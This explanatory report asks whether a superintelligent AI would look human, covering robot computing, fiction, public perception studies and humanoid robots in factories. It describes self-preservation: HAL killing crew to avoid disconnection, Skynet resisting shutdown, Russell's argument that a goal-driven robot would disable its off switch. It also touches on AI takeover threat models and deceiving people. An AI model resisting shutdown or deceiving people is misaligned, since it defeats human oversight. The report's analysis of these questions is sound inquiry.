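# Would a superintelligent AI look human? Robots, software and systems with no clear shape

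## What the form of an AI system consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as drafting a letter or recognising a face in a photograph. Most people use it through a screen. Fiction often portrays dangerous AI as a robot built like a person, such as the assassin in the 1984 film *The Terminator*. Many researchers who study the dangers of very capable AI expect forms that are much harder to picture: software running on many machines at once, a market of automated services, or a large group of programs working together.

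Whether a superintelligent AI would look human depends partly on how engineers build it. It also depends on what "form" means, because the word covers several things that are combined in a human being.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A program that outdid the leading researchers in every science, as well as the best negotiators and novelists, would qualify, but one that could only beat every grandmaster at chess would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early, similar definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which allowed a superintelligence to be one computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and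 they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Today's AI systems start from a *model*, a trained network stored as a copyable file of numbers called weights. The robot-control model π0 is small, with about three billion weights. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* that models of this kind need only about ten gigabytes of memory.

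A file does nothing until a computer runs it. An *instance* is one running use of a model, such as a single conversation or task. Two people talking to the same chatbot at the same time are using two instances of one model. Some philosophers use the word for a particular piece of hardware running the model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call that a physical instance. They use "virtual instance" for the model at work on one conversation, regardless of which hardware runs it. In this report, "instance" alone means a virtual instance.

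An *agent* is an instance given a goal and tools, which takes many steps without being told each one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. The agent receives an instruction, observes the room, works out the steps, hands the movements to a second model and tracks progress until the job is finished, which can take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. A *collective* is a group of agents whose behaviour is usefully described as that of one actor. Several robots that divide up the tidying of a room and keep one another informed would be a modest example.

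*Embodiment* means having a physical body, with sensors and moving parts, through which a system learns or acts. A robot arm with a camera has it, unlike a spelling checker. Roboticists also call a particular body "an embodiment". Parada reports that engineers can adapt one of Google DeepMind's models to a new two-armed embodiment in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the new body differs drastically in shape, sensors and the number of ways it can move.

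A *humanoid* is a robot with roughly human proportions, usually a head, torso and two arms, on legs or wheels. Apptronik's Apollo 2 is one example. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a low shelf, it walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps and sets it in the bin.

In the study of risk, a *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what it would need to succeed. In a threat model for a warehouse, an intruder might steal an engineer's password, log in to the server that directs the robots, and send them false commands. The intruder would need the password and a network connection but would not have to enter the building. A *takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. If AI systems ran a country's army and ministries, and no court, election or order could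 remove them, that would be a takeover. A software fault that blacked out the country for a week would not be a takeover, however much damage it did, because people would not have lost control permanently.

### Four things that "form" can mean

An engineer might describe an AI system's form as the hardware that does the computing, including the chips, the racks that hold them and the building around the racks. Another engineer might describe the running process, meaning the instance or instances at work and how they connect. A user would more likely describe the face, which is whatever the system presents to people. For a chatbot, the face is mostly a *persona*, the humanlike character a model presents in conversation, such as a patient assistant with a first name. A system's form also includes its means of acting on the world, which may be a mechanical hand or the ability to send emails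 or make bank transfers.

In a person, all four are in one place. The brain does the computing, the thinking happens inside it, and the face and hands are part of the same body, so anyone who can see the person knows roughly where everything is. Film robots usually have the same arrangement, which may be why the question "what would it look like?" seems to have a single answer.

A warehouse robot shows how widely the four can be separated. Robots have only recently begun to pack online orders, a job that was long too difficult to automate because the items, the packaging and the workflow vary so much. A model from Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that trains models for robots, packed orders at a customer's site for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, and human staff elsewhere step in when the model runs into trouble. The job doesn't require the computing to happen in any particular place.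 In October 2026 the company opened a trial service that lets customers direct their own robots with models hosted in the cloud, on computers in somebody else's data centre. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the customer uploads data, adapts a model to the task on the company's machines, and then uses the adapted model over the internet.

Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* compares the exchange between a robot and a data centre to the way programmers already use language models remotely, except that the robot is likely to send photographs and other sensor data and receive a list of actions. The robot carries out the actions, takes new pictures and sends them, and the cycle repeats. Each reply typically covers the next 10 to 50 actions, so the model need not run all the time. Adamopoulos and colleagues report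 that π0 needs one call every half second, with at most a tenth of a second of computing per call.

Suppose a packing robot works this way, and its supervisor types instructions into a chat window. The hardware is a set of processors in a building the supervisor has never visited. The running process is a series of short calculations. Going by the figures for π0, the model computes nothing for this robot during at least four-fifths of the shift, while the arms carry out the latest list of actions. The face is a courteous persona in the chat window, perhaps produced by a different model. The means of acting is a pair of arms at a packing table. Someone who asked to see "the AI" could reasonably be shown any of these, and none resembles the others.

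Each can also change while the rest stay the same. The computing hardware, for example, can be on the robot or elsewhere, and a worker nearby might not notice the difference. A powerful processor on the robot adds weight and cost, and Adamopoulos and colleagues cite a finding that computing on board can cut a robot's operating time by up to 45%. They propose using a server on the factory site instead. In their largest test, one server with four graphics processors ran eight different models for up to 64 robots and met the deadlines for 98% of requests. Microsoft Research's *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (2026) also reports that moving the computing off the robot can improve both task success and efficiency. But some robots have to work without a connection, and for these Google DeepMind offers a model that runs on the robot itself.

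The body can change just as freely. The model that walks Apollo 2 across a room also controls the Franka Duo, a non-humanoid machine with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers. One model may also control many robots, none of which is its body in the way that a person has a body. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes a model called DeepFleet that manages traffic in the company's warehouses by coordinating thousands of drive units, the wheeled robots that move about the floor.

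Delay limits how far a robot can be from the processors that control it, because a command computed from an old picture may no longer fit the scene. Modal (2026), a company that rents out processors and has hosted models for Physical Intelligence's robots, cut the network delay to 10 to 15 milliseconds, but only with a purpose-built connection and processors in the same region as the robots. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, instead divided the model between a large part in the cloud, which works out what the task requires, and a small part on the robot, which combines the latest result, however old, with what the camera shows now. In a pilot with a real robot arm, they added a full second of delay. The divided model still succeeded in eight of ten trials in a static scene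 and seven of ten in a changing one, while a rival method that had done equally well without the delay failed every time. Ten trials is a small number, but the result suggests that distance matters most for quick movements and much less for deciding what to do. Dividing the model also means that the running process is in two places at once.

### What follows for a superintelligence

The question of whether a superintelligence would look human should therefore be asked separately about its hardware, its running process, its face and its means of acting, because the answers may differ. A system could speak to everyone through a warm and thoroughly human persona while running in a windowless building and acting through bank accounts. If people don't specify which aspect they mean, they can argue about whether that system is humanlike without actually disagreeing.

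It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would have definite boundaries. We can usually tell where one person ends and another begins, but this is already unclear for chatbots. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a chatbot's user is talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin add candidates based on personas. People who want to count AI systems, hold one responsible or switch one off need to know what counts as one system. Bostrom's exclusion of companies runs into the same difficulty. Ten thousand agents might together outdo every human expert and answer through a single chat window. One could then hold a real-time conversation with the group, so Bostrom's example would no longer distinguish it from a superintelligence, and the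 dispute would be over whether the group is one intellect.

Which dangers an AI system poses depends partly on its form. Some threat models include a step that requires hands, wheels or weapons, while others may require only a network connection and someone willing to read a message. The system's boundaries also matter, because a plan to stop a dangerous system by cutting its power assumes that it is in a known place.

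Discussions of these dangers often conflate two claims, that an advanced AI would not look human and that it would not need a body to do great harm. People who dismiss the killer robot as a fantasy frequently mean both, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

The claim about appearance and the claim about danger could each be true without the other. An AI that could cause a catastrophe only through drones, driverless lorries and automated factories would look nothing like a person, but it would need many bodies. Alternatively, companies might put superintelligent models into humanoid robots because the world is built for human movements, which is the reason Parada gives for today's robots. If those models could do serious harm only through a network connection, the claim about danger would be true, but the claim about appearance would be false, at least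 for the means of acting.

The claims about appearance and danger also call for different evidence. Appearance is a matter of design, so it depends on what engineers find cheap and reliable and what customers will accept. To judge the claim about danger, one has to go through threat models and check what each step requires. Knowing that every future robot would be a box on wheels would not help anyone judge whether an AI without a robot could bring about a takeover.

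Every AI system runs on hardware that draws power and has a physical location, so "without a body" can only mean that the system lacks sensors and moving parts of its own. An AI without robots might still get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them, or break into machines that belong to somebody else. For a threat model, whether this is called acting without a body or acting with borrowed bodies matters much less than which physical actions the plan requires, at what stage, and who or what would carry them out.

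## The killer robot in fiction and the argument that AI need not resemble it

Robots that look like people and turn on them have appeared in fiction for about a century. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. Today, people's idea of a dangerous machine probably comes more from films, especially *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). In both films, though, the machine that decides to kill is a computer system without a human body.

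### The machines in the stories

R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on an island and ships them around the world. Čapek's word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. The factory makes its robots from a synthetic living substance, not metal, and forms it into organs, nerves and skin. They look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes a robot secretary for a woman. Domin, who runs the factory, tells her that old Rossum wanted to create a real human being. The younger Rossum, an engineer, wanted a cheap worker, so he left out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as the urge to play the violin. He also tried making giants about four metres tall, but they kept breaking.

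The robots have human bodies because the company sells them to replace people in existing jobs. Those jobs also make them dangerous. By the time of the revolt, robots do most of the world's work, governments have armed them as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. One of the factory's scientists has also been altering some robots to make them more human. The robots kill everyone except one builder, who later asks them why. One replies that whoever wants to be like people must kill and rule, and tells him to read history.

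HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Its hardware fills a small room, and it has a red camera lens for a face and a calm male voice. It acts through the ship, controlling the doors, the life support and the small work pods with mechanical arms. HAL learns by lip-reading that the two astronauts who are awake may disconnect it. It uses a pod to kill one of them outside the ship, switches off the life support of three sleeping crew members and refuses to let the last man back in. He forces his way in through an airlock, goes to the hardware room and removes the memory units one at a time.

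Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator*, is a network of military computers that starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. It never appears on screen in the first film. The audience mostly sees the android that Skynet sends back in time to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance. Skynet's other weapons include tanks and aircraft with no human features. The android looks human so that it can get past guards. Kyle Reese, a resistance soldier, explains that an earlier model had rubber skin and was easy to spot, so the new one has living tissue over its metal skeleton.

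*R.U.R.* is therefore the only one of these stories in which the machines that decide to rebel have human bodies of their own. But the machines in all three have human motives. Čapek's robots no longer want masters, HAL tells the man disconnecting it that it is afraid, and Skynet comes to see all people as a threat. Whether real AI would resemble these machines is thus a question about motives as well as bodies.

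### What people picture, and what the pictures do

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. Thirty-six people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, so the survey doesn't establish that films led people to associate AI with robots, although that is a natural guess.

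Chatbots have since given people another image of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. The question and the country both differ from those in the British survey, so the two figures for robots don't measure a decline. But the Pew result suggests that only a minority of people now picture a robot first, at least in the United States.

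People can evidently come to think of AI as more human without picturing a robot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains each made up 10% of the answers, and robots 8%. The shares for robots, teachers, friends and assistants rose over the period, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. The team also used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each answer better than "it". By that measure, humanlike metaphors became 34% more common, and friends and teachers were more humanlike than robots.

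When people are asked to draw AI, they often draw a human or a robot. In August 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Straka, Koch and colleagues asked 174 British employees to draw an AI they would like to work with (*How do employees imagine AI they want to work with*, 2023). Sixty-five drew a human figure or face and 50 drew a robot. Only 18 drew hardware such as a laptop or a smart speaker, and nobody drew a smartphone. All but eight of the human figures were smiling. The task partly explains these results, because a drawing needs a shape and an AI that one would like to work with sounds like a colleague. Still, the humanlike machine people picture may be a friendly one.

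Pictures online were even more one-sided. Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI on web search engines*, found that all of the top ten images for AI on Google and Yandex showed something humanlike. They counted schematic human brains as well as figures of metal, plastic or pixels, so the result doesn't mean that all the images showed robots.

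Newspapers illustrate AI with a wider range of images. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examines 818 images that accompanied articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. It compares 2019 with the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In both periods the most common subject was a person, usually someone the article was about. Robots fell from 16% of the objects pictured to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. But the share of robots that were humanoid rose from 80% to 97%. Only 8% of the articles on systems that generate text or images had a picture of a robot.

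The trend may have been different elsewhere. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used a computer to sort news images. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that robots were the most common type in that collection and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They add that the paper does not name all its news outlets and countries, which makes the finding hard to judge. The period also ends before ChatGPT's release, so the finding doesn't contradict the later fall in Germany.

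Critics of robot pictures assume that the pictures do some harm, for example by making people afraid of the wrong thing. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested part of this assumption with 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some participants saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a superhero film. Others saw two friendly household robots, Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, or no picture. The researchers also varied a sentence of text to mention AI's benefits, its dangers (including the end of humanity), both or neither. They then combined participants' answers to questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

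The pictures alone had no detectable effect on support for AI, but combined with the text they had a small one. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the optimistic sentence. Seeing a still picture once is a weak treatment compared with decades of films, and most participants were presumably already familiar with the Terminator. The experiment also measured support for AI rather than estimates of its risks.

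Research published in 2026 has looked at humanlike wording and design more than at pictures of robots. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to something that isn't human, such as a reference to how models "think". Others described the same facts neutrally. Among the 718 people who read one of these versions, the wording had little or no immediate effect on views about losing control of AI, blame for harms, or most other topics in the survey.

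A separate group of 97 people read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so one reading session can change minds. Even this group's answers were inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues also report that the warnings led people to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms. The evidence for this is thin, since the statistic is about the same size as one they call weak elsewhere in the paper. If the effect is real, worry about AI leads people to describe it as a person, so part of the link between fear and human form runs in the opposite direction from the one critics suppose.

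It is uncertain whether humanlike design raises or lowers people's sense of risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on chatbots that help people make decisions, cites an earlier finding that a more humanlike AI increases the sense of risk, though this depends on how it is designed. Its own hypothesis is only that a chatbot's humanlikeness affects the sense of risk in one direction or the other, perhaps through trust. In *Robots in the City* (2026), some of the 15 South Koreans who explained their safety judgments were wary of the humanoid in particular. One man thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anybody, but that a humanoid might malfunction, and he wouldn't feel safe meeting one in the middle of the night. Another had watched videos of humanoids thrashing about after a fall. These few comments are mostly about malfunctions, collisions and an unfamiliar presence,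 which are sensible worries about any machine that shares a pavement and have little to do with a robot uprising.

None of this shows whether the image of the killer robot misleads people about what an AI would need in order to do great harm. Cave and colleagues suggest that imagining AI with a body may draw attention to gun-toting robots and away from unfair algorithms. That seems plausible, but these studies measured attitudes and fears, not whether people who picture a robot think an AI without a body would be harmless.

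### Why an engineered mind need not be like ours

People have two arms and two legs because they descend from four-limbed animals, which descended from fish with two pairs of fins. Evolution could only modify existing bodies, but an engineer can start from scratch. For example, the drive units that move shelves around Amazon's warehouses have wheels instead of legs.

Similar reasoning applies to motives. Fear of death, jealousy and the wish for status plausibly helped our ancestors survive and have children. A system trained to predict text or steer a motor has no such ancestors, so its intelligence alone is no reason to assume it has these drives.

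Some philosophers and AI theorists describe this in terms of a space of possible minds. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, used the phrase in a 1984 paper that urged his colleagues to stop looking for a single line between things with minds and things without, and to study the many kinds of behaving system that could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic risks from AI, argued in 2008 that humans occupy a tiny region of this space because we all share nearly the same mental machinery. Bostrom gave the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, two very different people who would seem almost identical when compared with the full range of possible minds. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, a highly intelligent system could care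 only about something that no human would find worth wanting.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), offers a reason people find this hard to accept. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because they are like us but fails for minds that aren't. Old pulp magazine covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. The artists found women attractive, so they presumably didn't wonder why a giant insect would too.

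The supplement also describes the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine must think mechanically, and therefore badly. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, called it ridiculous to think that a computer would ever beat him. In 1996 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, offered a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". A year later it won their rematch. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and found such moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

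Deep Blue is good evidence that there is more than one way to play brilliant chess, but it also exposes a gap in the argument from possible minds. If a process quite unlike human thought can produce play that the world champion takes for human, then we can't infer much from a system's strange inner workings about how humanlike it will seem.

A more serious gap in the argument is that the width of a range of possibilities doesn't tell us which of them are likely. Almost every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but most books are readable because writers don't choose their letters at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either. They build what they can make work and sell, and they begin today's language models by training them on enormous quantities of human writing. A claim about which minds are likely has to be a claim about how developers build them.

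Bostrom allowed that we might be able to predict the motives of a digital mind, such as a copy of a particular brain, if it inherited them from a human template. A language model has learned to continue texts in which people boast, bargain, forgive and beg for their lives. Even though it is not a copy of anyone's brain, it would be surprising if none of that affected its behaviour. Čapek's robot, who learned from history that to be like people is to kill and rule, may be a better guess at how a machine could acquire human vices than a computer that turns hostile as soon as it becomes self-aware.

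How much a model inherits from human writing is an open question. An actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model that can write a convincing jealous letter may contain nothing that works like jealousy. Developers also train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which reinforces whatever works, even if a person wouldn't do it that way. So training on human writing makes some human traits more likely than they would be in a mind picked at random, but it doesn't guarantee a human mind.

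The argument from possible minds is therefore most useful as a warning not to assume that a system's running process has human motives just because the system is clever. It is much less useful for predicting the system's face, because companies want people to talk to their products and deliberately give chatbots humanlike personas. The evolutionary argument shows that a system doesn't need a human body to act, but whether engineers will choose one anyway depends on what it costs and where the machine has to work.

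### The dispute over the Terminator

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, used the evolutionary argument in 2019 to dismiss the fear of an AI takeover altogether. They argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so we have come to equate it with the urge to dominate.

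Zador and LeCun use other clever animals to argue that intelligence need not come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Because AI never went through natural selection, Zador and LeCun think it has no survival instinct and no reason to want to take over the world. They worry instead about people using AI as a weapon, lost jobs and failures in systems on which lives depend, and they think the Terminator distracts from these dangers. They can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a world war, but under human command.

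Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had answered the central step three years earlier. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he calls Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines leading armies of killer robots "just silly", but argues that a machine doesn't need an instinct in order to protect itself. A robot built only to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, and perhaps to deal with anyone who might interfere. This reason follows from having any goal, so neither evolution nor a programmer has to supply it.

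The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both hold, as Bostrom does, that intelligence does not determine a system's goal. They disagree about whether a goal that people supply also gives the system a motive to protect itself. Russell's argument applies only to a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly and understands what being switched off would mean. As a solution, he proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people value. It would treat a person's attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was about to do something wrong, and so would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

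Russell has the better argument here, even though he hasn't shown that every advanced AI would resist shutdown. Zador and LeCun need the stronger claim that a motive to resist shutdown would not arise without evolution, and one other way for it to arise is enough to cast doubt on that claim.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao objects to the whole vocabulary people use to discuss such machines. He accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as killer drones and runaway trading programs, and treats them as engineering problems. But he rejects the special fear of a mind beyond ours. He thinks people arrive at it by taking vague words for human traits, such as "self-awareness" or "general intelligence", and imagining a "super" version of each.

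Rao thinks that achievements in board games encourage the mistake, because "thinks more moves ahead" sounds like a measure of general intelligence. By that standard, he remarks, a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead. This is a fair criticism of anyone who extrapolates from a single number in a closed game. It also applies to Skynet, which becomes "self-aware" at 2:14 in the morning in the second Terminator film. It is less effective against Russell, whose coffee robot needs a goal and some understanding of its surroundings but no self-awareness in Rao's sense. Closed games are also no longer the only evidence, since Google DeepMind's robot agent already makes hundreds of decisions in a real room to finish one job.

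In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) defends the films. He concedes that an android with a shotgun is a poor guide to the risk, but argues that the part that matters happens off screen, when a defence system that people have trusted with everything launches a nuclear war. In the second film, its operators try to shut it down first and it fights back, which is close to what worries Russell. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that reassured readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, because a computer can obviously fire a missile.

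Yglesias also likes the films' politics. The heroine of the second film tries to prevent the disaster by destroying the research behind Skynet. The third film shows that as long as rival armies want such systems, wrecking one laboratory only delays them.

Critics usually have the android in mind, while Yglesias means Skynet, so they are largely talking about different characters. But an analogy depends on what the listener remembers, and Yglesias admits that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. The short conversation he recommends for explaining AI safety begins by telling the other person to forget the androids. That is an awkward way to start an analogy, but it takes only a sentence, and the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues gives little sign that the picture alone turns people against AI.

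Skynet would be misleading even without its soldiers, because it is a single system with a single will, and it turns from a tool into an enemy on a known date. Real systems might have no clear boundary and no such moment.

Skynet also starts with major advantages. In *Terminator 2*, the armed forces have already converted their bombers to fly without crews and removed human decisions from strategic defence before Skynet begins to learn. When it attacks, it fires at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. Skynet doesn't need a body for this, but it does need both countries' missiles, and the United States has already given it control of its own. The film fairly illustrates how a machine without a body could start a war, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that one could do so if nobody had connected it to the weapons.

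## Humanoid robots in factories and in the war in Ukraine

Engineers have been building humanoid robots for more than fifty years. Waseda University in Tokyo built WABOT-1 in the early 1970s, and Honda unveiled its walking ASIMO in 2000. Most of these robots stayed in laboratories or on stages. But in 2026, manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, carmakers tried them in their factories, and two of them carried supplies for Ukrainian soldiers.

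If engineers keep choosing the human shape, a very capable AI may one day act through bodies that look like ours, wherever its computing takes place. Their reasons for choosing it now matter because only some of them would still apply to a superintelligence.

### The case for a human shape

People have built the world around human bodies. Stairs, door handles, ladders, driver's seats and power drills all suit someone of roughly human height with two hands. A humanoid that worked as well as a person could take over a job without anyone widening a doorway or redesigning a tool. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), quotes the head of Figure, an American maker of humanoids, who sees a choice between millions of specialized robots and one humanoid that can do every task.

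Manufacturers could also mass-produce a single design, which should make it cheap. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*.

A human shape also helps with training. Language models could learn from a huge amount of existing text, but nobody has a comparable collection of robot movements. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026) gives an industry estimate that robots need about 100 million hours of good training data and that 500,000 hours are available. Recordings of people doing chores are much easier to get than recordings of robots. If a robot's arms bend where ours do and its cameras sit at eye level, engineers can translate those recordings of people into robot movements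 fairly directly. Figure plans to train its robots on first-person video of everyday tasks. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts and picking things up.

Humanoids might also save companies money on safety systems. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey, who estimates that the machine itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots. The remaining $80 goes on safety systems that protect people from heavy, fast equipment. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, weighs about 57 kilograms, far less than many industrial arms, so people might need less protection from it.

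Owners can change a robot's surroundings, which weakens the argument that robots need a human shape to work in places built for people. Brooks points out that online shops have moved towards soft packages that robots' suction cups can grab easily. The Chinese company Galbot runs automated shops, including one in Shanghai that fits more than 300 products into nine square metres. Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) notes that Galbot's G1 robot has two arms but moves on four wheels. An AI that could design a whole factory from scratch would have little reason to include stairs.

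A human shape therefore makes the most sense in places that people will keep using themselves. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, sees potential in homes and care facilities, where a robot has to use stairs, doors and ordinary tools.

### Hands, falls and wheels

Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992, and one of his companies sold thousands of them to factories. He now makes wheeled robots for warehouses, which gives him a commercial interest in the dispute. His main objection is that video leaves out most of what makes human hands skilful.

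The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. Her eyesight and muscles were the same in both films, but she had lost the sense of touch in her fingertips, and a robot that learns only from film never receives that information.

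Supporters of humanoids expect machine learning to get around this, as it did with speech, pictures and text. Brooks replies that in those fields engineers had already worked out how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had established which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. There is no such tradition for touch, and no established way to record, store and replay it.

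One reader of the essay raised the good objection that enough video might teach robots to use their hands, much as text taught language models to use language. Sceptics used to say that a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt, and language models proved them wrong. But a language model trains on text and produces text, whereas a robot hand has to produce forces, and video mostly shows movements.

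Engineers could fill that gap with force sensors or by letting robots practise, and Brooks doesn't rule this out. In reply to another reader, he limited his claim to training on ordinary video, the approach that Tesla and Figure had announced. He also predicts that it will take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. His argument about video doesn't establish that prediction, since companies can change their training methods well within that time.

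Brooks's other objection concerns walking. Today's humanoids keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can swing hard into anything nearby. The danger rises steeply with size, though small humanoids seem safe to stand beside. Doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy in its movements grows at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is a serious problem for a machine meant to work where people work.

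A commenter who said they helped make Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, answered that factories can fence humanoids off, as they do with other robots. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for a version that could safely work outside the fence. Fencing protects people, but it weakens the case for a human shape because the owner has already adapted the fenced area to the machine.

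Wheels avoid much of the difficulty, since a wheeled robot doesn't fall over just because it loses power. Some makers have already switched. The American company Reflex builds a two-metre robot with jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Brooks expects wheels to become normal within fifteen years. He predicts machines with one, two or three arms, grippers or suction cups, and perhaps cameras in their hands, and he thinks people will still call them humanoids.

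### Results in factories

UBTech, another large Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. Jacobs adds in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person still has to change the robot's hands or tools for different tasks, even though UBTech markets the robot as versatile.

A Reuters investigation, published in Khaleej Times as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), found similar difficulties at a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China. To produce training data, people there use headsets and handheld controllers to steer humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer about 50. According to Notebookcheck's report on the investigation, one staff member estimated that some of the robots reach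 about 20% of a human worker's speed or output.

Other trials have gone better. At a car factory owned by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, a new car leaves the line every 76 seconds. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* describes two humanoids that kept up with this pace and succeeded 90% of the time. In a later trial, the success rate was 98%, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. If a robot makes one attempt per car, a 90% success rate means a failure about every 13 minutes, and 98% means about one an hour. That is rapid progress, but a line with an error every hour still needs someone to watch it.

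In a longer test, BMW used a Figure 02 humanoid for ten months of 2025 to position metal parts for welding at its plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. The robot contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. In June 2026 BMW announced a new project with the next model, in logistics. This suggests that the first robot was of some use, but not that it was cheaper than the alternatives.

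The usual alternative to a humanoid is a fixed arm. Reuters reports that arms built for a specific manufacturing task are cheaper and more reliable. An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over and doesn't have to carry a battery. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, argues in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that to compete, humanoids will have to meet demanding industrial requirements for speed, energy use and maintenance costs. Legs don't help a robot meet any of these requirements when its work stays in one place.

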